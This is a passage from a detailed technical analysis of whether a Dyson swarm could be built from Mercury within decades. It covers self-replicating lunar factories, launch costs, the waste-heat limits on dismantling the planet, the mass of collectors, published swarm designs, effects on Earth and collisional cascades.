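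If factories on the Moon could never make chips, the cargo from Earth would grow exponentially, as in the 96 percent example. Planners who expect a factory to reach full closure may therefore do better to expand it slowly until it no longer needs imports, and faster after that.

Printer speed largely determines how fast the first generations can grow. Eight printers, each making half a kilogram an hour and running 70 percent of the time, produce about 49 tonnes in two years, enough for two or three of the heavier second-generation sets. Commercial printers of the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, so eight of them would not finish one set in that time. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most of the parts in metal, which they expect would be much faster.

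Ordinary factory machines are faster still. Shubov calculates that machines for rolling steel plate or making pipe produce their own weight in about two days, and that a complete chain of machines would take 12 to 20 days. But each machine does only one job, and the pipe machine alone weighs 25 tonnes. A small seed has to rely on slow machines that can make almost anything, so the shortest doubling times may be possible only once the factory is large enough to include fast, specialised ones.

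Electronics are the weakest part of the plan. The percentages in the table are targets, which rest on an expectation that robots will become skilled enough to build lithography machines on the Moon. They are not backed by a design for a lunar chip plant. The chips could be much cruder than the best on Earth, which would help. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough and do not estimate the cost of developing the technology.

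### What launches would cost

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, roughly estimated the cost of delivering this equipment on SpaceX's Starship (Clark 2026, *Import AI 480*). His figures are $1.5 billion for the 12-tonne version and $4.2 billion for the 41-tonne version at list prices, including the launches needed to refuel in orbit, or between $100,000 and $125,000 per kilogram landed on the Moon.

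These sums are small for a project of this kind, but at these prices incomplete closure soon becomes unaffordable. In the 96 percent example, the imports would cost about $400 million in the first year, $200 billion in the tenth and $200 trillion in the twentieth. If launches became a hundred times cheaper, the annual bill would reach the same levels less than seven years later.

If launches were cheaper, a civilisation with a large automated industry on Earth could send a seed of 10,000 tonnes instead of 100, including a small chip plant, and would not have to redevelop three centuries of industrial technology. The extra mass would save fewer than seven doublings, but it would let the factory start with better machines and make a larger share of its own parts.

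The seed in the Mercury estimate is much larger than any of these designs. It has to launch about a million tonnes a year from its first day, while NASA's factory would process only 4,500 tonnes of soil. Growing from that to a million tonnes would take about eight doublings. At NASA's rate of growth, and allowing for the night, that would take at least 11 years unless the builders shipped more equipment at the start.

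### Keeping people in charge

Shubov, at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, thinks a fully autonomous factory could need technology that takes centuries to develop, and that people might build one only after they had settled the solar system. He therefore proposes a "guided" factory, which makes simple machinery from local materials and gets its most complicated equipment from Earth. Operators on Earth would probably run a lunar factory remotely, while factories farther away would need astronauts.

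The factory's equipment can be lighter if parts that are hard to make are imported. A potassium-vapour turbine weighs 4 to 5 kilograms per kilowatt, but it would have to come from Earth. A Stirling engine, a simpler heat engine that the factory could make more easily, weighs 18 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt. Shubov also doubts that a lunar base could make solar cells, because their layers are less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. He would ship the bare cells from Earth and make their glass covers on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues, by contrast, include solar-cell production from the first generation.

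Shipping the cells is sensible for a colony but would be hopeless for a complete swarm. At the 1,700 watts per kilogram Shubov quotes for bare cells, the swarm's cells alone would weigh about as much as the Moon.

Shubov expects such a factory to grow into a civilisation of 10 quadrillion people after about 50 doublings. It would generate 3 × 10^24 watts, a little under 1 percent of the Sun's output. He hopes for a doubling time of less than a year and expects the team of astronauts to grow along with the factory. A team of ten would reach about 10 quadrillion after 50 doublings, but no human population can double every year. For the factory to grow that fast, AI would have to take over nearly all of the operators' work.

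### What engineers have tested

Working self-copying devices exist only in very simple forms. Freitas mentions several that researchers had built by 1980, all of which needed specially prepared surroundings. Freitas and Zachary recount that in 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots, supervised by 100 people. Such plants automate only the last steps of the supply chain.

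Another NASA report from 1980, Vontiesenhausen and Darbro's *Self-replicating systems*, laid out a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate the technology. Four decades later, Shubov wrote that nobody had built a self-replicating factory.

Tests of individual steps have gone further. Engineers from NASA and its partners have field-tested robotic excavators, and in 2008 and 2010 they ran prototype lunar chemical plants on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii. The plants use hydrogen or carbon to extract oxygen from soil. As of 2016, according to Metzger and colleagues, these basic oxygen systems were the only lunar chemical plants that NASA had developed and field-tested. Researchers had described ways to make metals and solar cells from lunar soil, but those descriptions are much weaker evidence than a plant that ran for years and made its own spare parts would be.

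Opinions differ widely on how soon self-replicating technology will arrive. *Self replicating probes in SETI*, which describes a way to 3D print simple computing circuits from materials found in space, calls the technology "under development and imminent". That is hard to reconcile with Shubov's timeline of centuries. Printing circuits would address the hardest gap in closure, but the method would still have to produce reliable computers in large numbers.

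The robots would also need skilled hands to assemble and repair everything else. Clark describes a glove Meta has developed to record how human hands touch and move objects, which cameras often miss because the object blocks the view. Robot makers were still collecting this kind of data in late 2026, so the technology for fine assembly work was probably not mature. Robots on the Moon could at first rely on people or AI on Earth, because a signal takes only about two and a half seconds to go there and back.

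The cost of development is uncertain too. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) recommends building up the industry alongside a crewed lunar outpost. It estimates that the outpost and the industrial hardware together would take less than 30 percent of the civil space budgets of the countries that run the International Space Station.

A large part of the cost is design work, which AI could speed up. Shubov thinks the system for shaping and assembling parts might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years of theory and experiment. Enough AI engineers could do the theory quickly, but the experiments would take longer, because some faults appear only after machines have worked for months in dust and vacuum. Builders could run many experiments at once and test most of the equipment in vacuum chambers on Earth. Even so, they might have to watch at least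 one generation of machines build the next before trusting the factory to grow unattended.

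## Could a planet be taken apart in decades without melting the equipment?

Even if a factory on Mercury could copy itself, it would have to stay cool. Throwing a planet into space takes so much power that a modest amount of waste heat would warm the surface until the launchers melted. This is the strongest physical objection to the 31-year figure. Equipment in space can cool only by radiating, and *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a paper about hypothetical computing swarms around black holes, notes that this tightly limits the power a component can handle at a given temperature.

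### How hot the surface would get

In the 31-year estimate, most of Mercury leaves in the last four years, or 1.26 × 10^8 seconds. To supply the planet's binding energy in that time, the launchers have to do useful work at an average rate of

1.8 × 10^30 J ÷ 1.26 × 10^8 s ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 W.

Lifting material always turns some power into heat. thequantummilkman assumes that each joule spent on lifting comes with another joule of heat at the surface, which is more generous than the paper's own figures. A surface at temperature T (in kelvins) radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ, the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, is 5.67 × 10^-8. Mercury, with an area of 7.5 × 10^13 square metres, would have to reach about 7,600 K to radiate 1.4 × 10^22 watts.

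The Sun's surface is about 5,800 K, and no known solid survives much above 4,000 K. The planet's peak temperature would be higher still, because the launch rate keeps rising until the planet is gone. Launching takes 10^23 watts at the end of the reconstructed schedule, which would heat the planet's surface above 12,000 K.

The same law gives the shortest time in which launchers could remove the planet at a temperature they can stand. Let f be the waste heat released at the surface for each joule of lifting energy, U the binding energy and A the planet's area. The total heat is fU, and the surface can shed AσT⁴ of it each second, so

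t = f U / (A σ T⁴).

The table gives the results for f = 1.

| Surface temperature | What has happened by then | Heat radiated (watts) | Time from the formula (years) | Time allowing for shrinkage (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Aluminium has melted | 4.2 × 10^18 | 13,000 | 22,000 |
| 2,000 K | Iron and most rock have melted | 6.8 × 10^19 | 840 | 1,400 |
| 3,000 K | Iron and silicates are boiling | 3.4 × 10^20 | 170 | 280 |
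| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant solids are melting | 1.1 × 10^21 | 50 | 90 |

The times in the last column are longer because the planet has less surface to radiate heat from as it shrinks. Its gravity also weakens, so each kilogram takes less energy to lift. For a planet of uniform density, these two effects cancel exactly, so the launchers can remove mass at a constant rate. But the first kilograms set that rate, and they need 9 megajoules each, while the average over the whole planet is 5.4. The work therefore takes five-thirds as long as the simple formula gives.

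Working machinery probably belongs near the top of the table, because ordinary electronics fail well below 1,000 K and iron loses its magnetism at about 1,040 K. Refrigerators could keep some equipment cooler than its surroundings, but thequantummilkman points out that a refrigerator's hot side can melt too. Refrigerators also add heat. Keeping machines at 500 K with radiators at 2,000 K takes at least three joules of work for every joule removed. The radiators then have to shed at least four times as much heat, which raises the time from 1,400 years to at least 5,600.

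Another of thequantummilkman's ideas is to launch from tungsten barges floating on lava. The launchers might survive the heat, but the equipment that receives the power beam might not, since few materials could both stay solid and convert light efficiently at such temperatures.

### How much of the heat has to be on the planet

The time needed depends on the surface temperature and on f, the ratio of heat released on the surface to energy used for lifting. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 9 megajoules per kilogram for launching and 81 for everything else. If all 81 became heat on the surface, f would start at 9 and rise as lifting became easier. Removing Mercury with its surface at 2,000 K would then take about 37,000 years.

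The paper leaves unclear how much of this heat would be released on Mercury and how much at the factories in orbit. Heat is easy to shed in orbit. Processing the whole planet in four years at 81 megajoules per kilogram releases about 2 × 10^23 watts, which radiators at 1,000 K could shed with about 1/11,000 of the finished swarm's area. Any sensible design would therefore refine as little as possible on the ground, even though this means also launching the useless half of the rock.

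That leaves the losses in receiving the power and launching the rock, which give

f = 1 / (receiver efficiency × launcher efficiency) − 1.

Bradbury suggested beaming the power down as laser light of a single colour, which solar cells tuned to that colour might convert to electricity with 70 to 90 percent efficiency. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a theoretical efficiency close to 100 percent for superconducting coilguns, which launch a projectile by accelerating it with a series of magnetic coils. But they assume only 50 percent when calculating the energy needed to send probes to other galaxies. Superconductors must be kept very cold, which would be hard on a planet at 1,000 K.

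The next table gives the time to remove Mercury in years, allowing for shrinkage.

| Losses at the surface | f | At 1,000 K | At 2,000 K | At 4,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the power | 1 | 22,000 | 1,400 | 90 |
| Receivers and launchers each 90 percent efficient | 0.23 | 5,300 | 330 | 21 |
| Receivers and launchers each 99 percent efficient | 0.02 | 460 | 28 | 2 |

Better machines can take a planet apart in decades, but only if they lose no more than about 2 percent of the power while standing on molten rock. To finish in four years at 1,000 K, they could lose no more than about 0.02 percent.

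The limit would also take effect early. If nine-tenths of the beamed power heated the surface, the surface would reach 1,000 K about 23 years into the reconstructed schedule and 2,000 K after about 26. The swarm would then be supplying less than a millionth of its final power. From that point, its owners could add collectors only at a fixed rate, however much power they had, so exponential growth would stop about twenty doublings short of full power.

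### Does concentrating the power break the second law?

A different objection, from a critic on an online forum, was that the plan violates the second law of thermodynamics. Mirrors and lenses cannot make sunlight more intense than it is at the Sun's surface. If they could, they would heat a target hotter than the Sun, and an engine running between the two would produce free energy. The critic concluded that the maximum power that could be focused on Mercury is the Sun's output multiplied by the square of the ratio of Mercury's radius to the Sun's. The critic put this at about 10^15 watts, a billion times less than the 10^24 watts in the paper's graph.

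The rule about mirrors is correct, but the figure is wrong because the critic took the Sun's radius to be half a million times Mercury's. The actual ratio is about 285. With that ratio, mirrors could deliver up to 4.7 × 10^21 watts, which falls short of 10^24 watts by a factor of about 200.

Sandberg replied that the paper did not rely on mirrors to deliver the power. As he remembered it, the collectors would turn sunlight into electricity, or into microwaves that antennas on Mercury would receive, and the losses would be well below orders of magnitude. The misreading is understandable, since the preprint does mention large mirrors, but these concentrate sunlight onto "focal points" where a heat engine or solar cells would convert it into useful work. The collectors could then beam that work elsewhere.

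The critic was wrong to answer that conversion makes no difference because the second law forbids concentrating heat by any method. The law forbids moving heat from a colder body to a hotter one *with no other effect*, but a collector also radiates low-temperature heat into space. Suppose a collector at 400 K absorbs three joules of sunlight, turns one into electricity and radiates the other two. Dividing heat by temperature gives a rough measure of entropy, which cannot fall overall under the second law. The sunlight brings in 3 ÷ 5,800, or about 0.0005 joules per kelvin, and the waste heat carries away 2 ÷ 400, or 0.005. That is about ten times as much, so the law allows the remaining joule to heat something far hotter than the Sun. Solar panels could power a fusion experiment, whose plasma reaches more than 100 million degrees. An engine running on that heat would return at most the electricity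 that went in.

Electricity and laser beams can therefore deliver as much power to Mercury as the collectors can supply. But whatever form the power arrives in, any of it that does not leave as motion or chemical energy becomes heat. Others in the discussion who rejected the critic's first argument accepted this one. The critic then claimed that Mercury would need radiators with more than a billion times its surface area, but the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives about 240,000 times for 10^24 watts at 1,000 K.

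Sandberg also accepted that waste heat is hard to remove and could slow mining concentrated in one place, and he took this as a reason to mine at many sites in the asteroid belt. He had come to prefer thin foil collectors, which would need so little material that the largest asteroids could supply it. He worried more about how many of each kind of machine to build at each stage. In his reply, he dropped the plan to dismantle Mercury quickly but kept the idea that a swarm could be finished in decades.

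### Putting the heat into the rock

Leitl raised the same objection to Bradbury in 1999, saying the bottleneck was how much power the planet's surface could tolerate. Bradbury admitted he had glossed over this and proposed putting the heat first into the planet, then into the departing cargo and finally into radiators.

Mercury is too small to absorb all the heat. Warming the entire planet by 1,000 K would absorb 1.6 × 10^29 joules, or 9 percent of the heat that must be disposed of when f is 1, assuming a specific heat of 500 joules per kilogram per kelvin, which thequantummilkman considers typical of Mercury's minerals. At the rate heat is produced in the last four years, the planet would warm by that much in less than five months.

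The planet also couldn't absorb the heat fast enough. Rock conducts so poorly that heat would spread only about 16 metres down in four years, while the miners would remove about 600 kilometres of depth a year. Drilling deep enough to spread the heat by other means would be a huge project, and the core is already hot. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge some concern about how to cool the core, but suggest its heat could help power the work.

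Since mining would advance faster than the heat, it makes more sense to send the heat away with the rock. Rock heated by 1,000 K before launch carries off 0.5 megajoules per kilogram. That would remove all the waste heat if the receivers and launchers together were about 95 percent efficient at the start, when lifting each kilogram takes 9 megajoules. A slightly lower efficiency would be enough later. The surface would then have little heat left to radiate, and the limit in the tables would largely disappear.

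Bradbury imagined freezing the outside of pods of molten rock just long enough to launch them, or pouring the melt into crucibles of sapphire or tungsten carbide. Leitl doubted that launchers could carry off much heat this way, because their coils would get very hot. Coolant would have to move heat from the coils to the next load of rock, which works only while the rock is cooler than the coils. Rock from deep in the planet would already be too hot. Hot cargo might therefore speed up the removal of the outer layers a good deal but help less with the rest.

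### Catching the rock from orbit

thequantummilkman also describes a way to keep most of the heat off the ground. A catapult would toss rock a few hundred metres up, and a massive metal scoop, passing close to the surface at nearly escape velocity, would fold around it and carry it away. Lifting a kilogram 500 metres on Mercury takes only about 2 kilojoules, less than a four-thousandth of the energy needed to launch it. Even an inefficient catapult would barely warm the planet.

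The collision heats the scoop instead. At that speed, it releases about 9 megajoules per kilogram of rock, enough to vaporise much of the rock if the heat stayed there. The scoop would have to weigh about 16 times as much as its catch to warm by less than 1,000 K. To take Mercury apart in four years, the scoops would need a total mass of about 1 percent of the planet's if each made a catch every day, and more if they needed longer to cool. Other spacecraft would have to restore the speed that each scoop lost. A scoop that flew too low would hit the ground at over four kilometres a second.

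The idea breaks no physical law, and it would reduce surface heating more than any plausible improvement in launchers. But thequantummilkman does not settle how large the scoops must be to survive or how soon they could be used again.

### Boiling, blasting and spinning

Machines would not need to survive on Mercury's surface if the planet were vaporised. Bradbury suggested doing this and letting the gas condense on thin surfaces high above the planet, which would radiate the heat away. If the Sun's whole output fell on Mercury, the planet would reach about 97,000 K, and thequantummilkman calculated that the average silicon atom would then move at 8,600 metres per second, twice the escape velocity. Atomic speed scales with the eighth root of power, so a 256th of the Sun's output would still bring the average silicon atom to about escape velocity.

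Even that is only about 1 percent of a finished swarm's useful power. Boiling could speed up the last few doublings, but an industry limited to a surface at 2,000 K would first have to cover about thirteen doublings some other way. The industry would also have to catch the gas before it fell back or escaped into orbit around the Sun.

Explosives would let the surface cool while no equipment is on it. thequantummilkman suggests shaped charges of antimatter, with the miners returning after each blast. But explosives don't change how fast the planet radiates at a given temperature. To shed an average of 1.4 × 10^22 watts, it would have to spend much of its time above 7,000 K, as glowing vapour. One very large explosion would avoid the wait for cooling, because the debris would carry its heat away. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, puts the energy needed to blow a planet apart at roughly its gravitational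 energy. For Mercury, that means at least ten billion tonnes of antimatter, which only a civilisation that already had a large part of a swarm could easily make.

Crashing Ceres, the largest asteroid, into Mercury would not release enough energy to take the planet apart. At 40 kilometres per second, Ceres would deliver about 7.5 × 10^29 joules, less than half of Mercury's binding energy, and much of that would turn to heat. thequantummilkman suggests the impact could save time early on by throwing some rock into space at once, but anyone able to move Ceres could probably make collectors out of it instead.

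Dyson's method, described in an interview on Web of Stories, was to use electromagnetic forces to spin a planet faster and faster until "the equator flies away". In Freitas's more detailed account, engineers would lay conducting cables along the lines of latitude, and a stream of orbiting generators would push against the cables' magnetic field. Armagh Planetarium's *whatever happened to dyson spheres* gives a time of tens of thousands of years for a planet like Jupiter, which is a poor guide to the time needed for Mercury.

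Mercury's equator would start to come loose when the planet was turning about once every 85 minutes. By then the generators would have supplied about a third of the binding energy. Spinning the planet makes launchers unnecessary, but the cables carry current along the surface, so any electrical losses count towards f, just as a launcher's do. Using light to spin the planet would avoid the cables, but thequantummilkman calculates that this would take 11 years with the Sun's entire output, which would not be available while the swarm was still being built.

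### Giving the planet larger radiators

If the surface is too small to shed the heat, the builders could extend it. Bradbury proposed growing towers of diamond-like material with radiators on top, pumping coolant up to them and leaving gaps for the power beams. thequantummilkman considers orbital rings for the same purpose. An orbital ring is a band of material that circles a planet faster than an ordinary satellite would, so it pushes outwards and can use magnets to hold up a platform that stays still above the ground. Stacked rings could support pipes and radiators far from the planet. Orion's Arm's *Planetary Resource Extraction and Disassembly*, an article written for a science-fiction setting, describes a shell that both collects the mined material and radiates the waste heat.

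Folding more radiators into the same space would remove little extra heat, because they would radiate onto one another. The area of the outermost surface limits how much heat can escape. With f = 1 and radiators at 1,000 K, removing Mercury in four years would require about 3,400 times the planet's surface area, or a sphere with a radius of 140,000 kilometres. If the radiators weighed one kilogram per square metre, as Bradbury assumes, they would contain less than a millionth of Mercury's mass. With receivers and launchers at 90 percent efficiency and radiators at 2,000 K, the sphere's radius would fall to 17,000 kilometres, about seven times Mercury's.

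Enough material would therefore be available early in the project. The difficulty is pumping 10^21 watts or more of heat through thousands of kilometres of pipe, on a structure that stands on a shrinking planet and has to let a stream of rock out and power beams in. thequantummilkman is unsure how much energy it would take just to keep the rings stable. Large radiators could plausibly speed up the work by a factor of ten or a hundred, but no detailed design shows that they could restore the four-year schedule.

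### Mining smaller bodies, or less of Mercury

Heat hardly limits how fast small bodies can be taken apart. For a given density, binding energy grows as the fifth power of a body's radius and surface area only as the square, so the shortest removal time grows as the cube. With f = 1 at 1,000 K, and allowing for the body's shrinking surface, the shortest time is 22,000 years for Mercury, about 25 years for Ceres and about two weeks for an asteroid 100 kilometres across. Machines could work on thousands of asteroids at once.

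Leitl pointed out that miners on an asteroid may not need launchers. They could move material outwards to the rim, which would flatten the body and give it more surface to cool from. They would still have to keep the refineries off the asteroid, in open space, where each can have its own radiators. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators*, a critique of the idea that tiny machines could quickly consume a planet, puts the energy needed to break rock's chemical bonds at about 10 megajoules per kilogram. If refining released that much heat on the surface of a 100-kilometre asteroid, the two weeks would become about 700 years.

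Most asteroids are also beyond Mars, where sunlight is far weaker than at Mercury, and their material has a long way to travel. Bradbury therefore considered starting on Mercury, continuing until the planet and the machines began to melt, and then using the power gained to dismantle the asteroids one by one. Independently, thequantummilkman suggests much the same plan. This seems the most practical way to avoid melting the equipment, because it uses Mercury while growth is fast and the heat is manageable, and it requires no structure larger than a refinery with radiators.

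Taking only part of Mercury would also help. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), which considers using a swarm to strip material from the Sun, repeats the view that a swarm made from Mercury could be ready "in a matter of decades". Its swarm would orbit very close to the Sun and need only 0.7 percent of the planet's mass. With f = 1, launchers could remove that much in about 160 years at 1,000 K or 10 years at 2,000 K. At 90 percent efficiency, the time at 1,000 K falls to 37 years. Waste heat therefore does not rule out removing enough material for a swarm of that mass within decades.

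The asteroid belt contains a similar amount of material, about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms. If half of it were usable, a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun could have 28 grams per square metre of collector, about 1/140 of Armstrong and Sandberg's 3.92 kilograms.

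## How much material does a swarm need, and would it last?

The mass of a swarm is its area multiplied by its areal density, the mass of each square metre of collector. A full sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has a fixed area of 4.2 × 10^22 square metres, so the areal density determines whether the builders have to take a planet apart or only mine its surface.

### From half a planet to a few hundred metres of rock

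The table compares three collectors. The first is Armstrong and Sandberg's, the second weighs as much as Binder's plastic solar film, and the third is a foil so light that sunlight could hold it up. The last two columns give the shortest time in which launchers could lift the rock without heating Mercury's surface above the stated temperature, assuming that half the rock is usable and half the power used at the surface turns to heat.

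| Mass per square metre | Mass of a full swarm (kg) | Share of Mercury's mass | Lifting time at 1,000 K | Lifting time at 2,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.92 kg | 1.65 × 10^23 | 50 percent | 22,000 years | 1,400 years |
| 0.1 kg | 4.2 × 10^21 | 1.3 percent | 570 years | 36 years |
| 0.77 g | 3.2 × 10^19 | 0.01 percent | 4 years | 3 months |

A swarm with a mass of 0.1 kilograms per square metre would require mining roughly all of Mercury's crust, to a depth of about 40 kilometres. The lightest foil would require only the top 300 metres. Miners could also get the material for the foil from Ceres instead, because the foil swarm would weigh about 3 percent as much as Ceres.

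The lifting times fall almost as fast as the mass does. Lifting one kilogram off a planet of mass M and radius R takes GM/R joules, where G is the gravitational constant. The binding energy U of a planet of uniform density is 3GM²/5R, so lifting a small fraction α of its mass takes

αM × GM/R = 5/3 αU.

For the foil, α is about 0.0002, counting the useless half of the rock. The launchers would need 6 × 10^26 joules, which the Sun gives off in a second and a half. If the receivers and launchers were each 90 percent efficient, the lifting time at 1,000 K would fall from four years to one year.

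Lighter collectors also make the swarm grow faster, because each one can launch the material for more successors. The full swarm would be operating after about 26 years with collectors of 0.1 kilograms per square metre, or about 16 years with foil of 0.77 grams per square metre, instead of 41 years. These figures ignore heat and keep the five-year lag and everything else in the Mercury reconstruction unchanged. Waste heat would add a few years at most to the foil swarm's schedule, but at 1,000 K it could still add centuries to the schedule of the 0.1-kilogram design.

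### A foil that sunlight can hold up

The figure of 0.77 grams comes from the pressure of sunlight. Light carries momentum equal to its energy divided by the speed of light, c. At a distance r from a star of luminosity L, a surface that absorbs all the light falling on it therefore feels an outward pressure of L/(4πr²c). Gravity pulls each square metre inwards with a force of GMσ/r², where M is now the star's mass and σ the areal density. The two balance when

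σ = L / (4πGMc).

A foil that absorbs all the sunlight hitting it can hover, with light pressure balancing the Sun's gravity, if its mass is 7.7 × 10^-4 kilograms per square metre. This figure is the same at any distance from the Sun because sunlight and gravity weaken at the same rate. Engineers call an object that hovers this way a statite, short for static satellite. A lighter foil would be pushed away unless it tilted or let some light through, and a heavier one has to orbit.

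A perfect mirror can weigh twice as much, or about 1.5 grams per square metre, because it reverses the light's momentum instead of only absorbing it. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) analyses this case. But a perfect mirror collects no power itself, so it would have to direct the light to a heavier power station, which could not hover without mirrors to hold it up.

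Aluminium at 0.77 grams per square metre would be about 0.0003 millimetres thick. A plain foil this thin is much easier to make than a working collector this thin. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, each square metre receives 9,000 watts, so 0.77 grams of material would have to absorb that power, convert some of it, transmit the result and get rid of the rest as heat. The two light-absorbing layers in Binder's film would weigh about 4 grams per square metre, five times the whole allowance, before adding any wiring or a transmitter.

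Cooling is a problem for heavier collectors too. In a complete sphere, heat radiated inwards lands on other collectors, so all the heat has to leave through the outer face. At Mercury's distance the average temperature would be about 630 K, or 570 K if a third of the power left as beams for use farther out. Bare metal would get hotter because it radiates poorly. These temperatures would ruin a plastic film and most of today's solar cells. Moving the swarm outwards would cool it, but its area, and therefore its mass, would grow with the square of its distance from the Sun.

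The foil also has to keep facing the right way. If it tilts, the light supports it less and pushes it sideways. Lacki (2025) adds in *Ground to Dust* that meteoroids could chip its reflective surface and that the Sun's brightness varies by about 0.1 percent over its eleven-year cycle. Nothing naturally returns a displaced foil to its place, because gravity and light pressure balance at any distance from the Sun. McInnes finds that a static swarm of hovering reflectors is unstable, but that a dense cloud of them could in principle stabilise itself. His model is deliberately simple, and damaged foils would still need repair.

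The 0.77-gram swarm is therefore best read as a lower limit on mass. About 0.1 kilograms per square metre seems a more reasonable target for a working collector. Binder's film has about that mass and includes solar cells, though the film would need more heat-resistant materials. Even at ten times the hovering limit, a swarm would need only a third of Ceres's mass.

### Smith's mirrors around Mars

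Published designs are much heavier than the foil. Smith's *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* proposes 5.5 billion mirrors orbiting Mars rather than the Sun. Each mirror has a radius of 10 metres and weighs about 290 kilograms, or 0.92 kilograms per square metre. Electronics and other equipment make up 200 kilograms of that. The mirrors would reflect sunlight to power stations on the Martian surface, which would beam energy to satellites near Earth. Smith chose mirrors over solar cells because they are easier to make from Martian materials, and Mars over Mercury mainly because it is cooler and easier to reach.

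The swarm is meant to deliver 18.5 terawatts, the world's energy use in 2019. Its mirrors would catch only about two trillionths of the Sun's output, and 0.74 to 2.77 percent of that captured light would reach Earth as power. Smith's abstract wrongly describes these percentages as shares of the Sun's output.

Some of the other inputs need correcting. Smith gives each mirror a thickness of 5 centimetres and a mass of 89 kilograms, but a mirror that thick would weigh about 89 tonnes. The stated mass corresponds to a thickness of 0.05 millimetres. Smith also places Mars at 1.88 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is actually the length of the Martian year in Earth years. The correct figure is 1.52, and sunlight there is about 50% stronger than at the distance Smith used, which would reduce the number of mirrors needed by a third. The chosen orbit, 55 kilometres up, is too low, because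 spacecraft already use the air at about 100 kilometres to slow down. None of these errors rules out a similar swarm in a higher orbit.

Smith's construction model is more useful here because it shows what happens when one kind of machine does not multiply. An electromagnetic launcher sends up a mirror every five seconds, or 6.3 million a year. With a single launcher, the swarm falls far short of its target even after 125 years, however much power is available. If the builders add one launcher a year and put 90 percent of the power into expansion, they reach the target in 47 years. But launch capacity then grows by the same amount each year instead of doubling, so it would take about 30 million years for the mirrors to catch all the Sun's light.

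### Peters's solar cells beyond Mars

In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) works on a scale nearly a trillion times larger. He asks whether ordinary solar-cell physics would work in a structure around the Sun, and how that structure would affect the Earth. He told pv magazine that he started out of curiosity and that a project of this size is, for now, "absurd and comical".

Solar cells work less well when hot, so Peters adds a black outer layer to radiate heat. A complete sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun would still reach about 400 K, limiting its efficiency to 25 percent. The best material would have a band gap (the least energy a particle of light needs to free an electron in the cell) of about 1.3 electronvolts, close to silicon's 1.1.

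Peters's example is a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, beyond the orbit of Mars. It covers 22 percent of the sky as seen from the Sun and turns 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity, or 1.56 × 10^25 watts. It needs 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, or 0.46 kilograms per square metre. That is a layer a fifth of a millimetre thick, about as thick as the wafers in today's solar panels.

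The total is about 40 percent of Mercury's mass, but the planet's rock doesn't contain enough silicon. Smith describes Mercury as 70 percent iron and 30 percent rock, with a crust that is 29 percent silicon. If the rest of the rock has a similar silicon content, the planet's rock holds less than a quarter of the silicon Peters's swarm needs. Peters thinks there are several ways to find enough material in the solar system. Thinner cells would also solve the problem, since at 0.1 kilograms per square metre the same area would weigh about 2.8 × 10^22 kilograms.

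### What a swarm would do to the Earth

Peters places the cells so far out partly to protect the Earth. A swarm beyond the Earth's orbit doesn't block the planet's sunlight, but the collectors radiate some heat back onto it. In the 22 percent design, this would warm the Earth by less than 3 K, which Peters compares to the current course of global warming. A complete sphere just outside the Earth's orbit would surround the planet with walls at about 400 K, hotter than boiling water. The Universe Today headline *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* is fair for the complete sphere but not for Peters's partial one.

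A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would cut off the Earth's sunlight and replace it with about the same amount of energy in infrared. Plants cannot live on infrared, so nearly all life on the surface would eventually die unless people supplied artificial light.

A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit might warm the Earth by less than the 140 K that Project Dyson's *New Scientific Research Shapes Our Dyson Swarm Strategy* (2026) attributes to Peters. That figure is hard to reconcile with conservation of energy, because such a swarm cannot steadily radiate more than the Sun supplies. The Earth now reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight it receives. If it instead absorbed all of the swarm's infrared, a simple energy balance gives a rise of about 25 K. A rise of 140 K is much more consistent with a sphere that encloses the Earth.

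The builders could instead leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight. An open band 860,000 kilometres wide, running all the way around the Sun at Mercury's distance, would let light from the whole Sun reach the Earth throughout the year. The swarm would lose less than 1 percent of its light. Hovering foils could stay out of the band. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit, so orbiting collectors would have to pass through the band, but they could turn edge-on as they did.

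Leaving a gap, however, would overheat the Earth, which would receive its normal sunlight plus nearly as much energy again as infrared from the swarm. To prevent this, the collectors would have to radiate mostly to the north and south, or the Earth would need a shield that reflected infrared but let sunlight through. An industry able to build the swarm could probably do either. A civilisation that wanted to keep the Earth habitable would need such protection well before the swarm was complete, or would have to stop at a few percent of the Sun's output.

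### How a neglected swarm destroys itself

A finished swarm would be a dangerous place for a collector that could not steer. Lacki, an astronomer who studies possible signs of alien technology, calculated how long swarms would last if their owners abandoned them. If the orbits are random, the average time before one collector hits another is roughly

t = (orbital period / 2πF) × (thickness of the swarm / its radius),

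where F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm catches. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance, as thick as its radius, this is 0.16 years, or about two months.

The swarm would be destroyed much sooner, in about 2.3 days, because the debris does most of the damage. At 30 kilometres per second, a fragment carries enough energy to shatter an object about 4,500 times its mass. The first collisions produce mostly fine debris, which cannot shatter a whole collector but blasts larger pieces out of it. Some of those pieces can destroy other collectors, producing more debris in a runaway process called a collisional cascade. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) compares it to the threat facing satellites around the Earth, which already use propellant to dodge one another.

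Applying Lacki's formulas at Mercury's distance, where collectors move at 48 kilometres per second, gives even shorter times.

| Share of sunlight caught | Average time before a collision | Time for the cascade to destroy the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 38,000 years | 700 years |
| One thousandth | 38 years | 8 months |
| One hundredth | 4 years | 4 weeks |
| All of it | 2 weeks | 6 hours |

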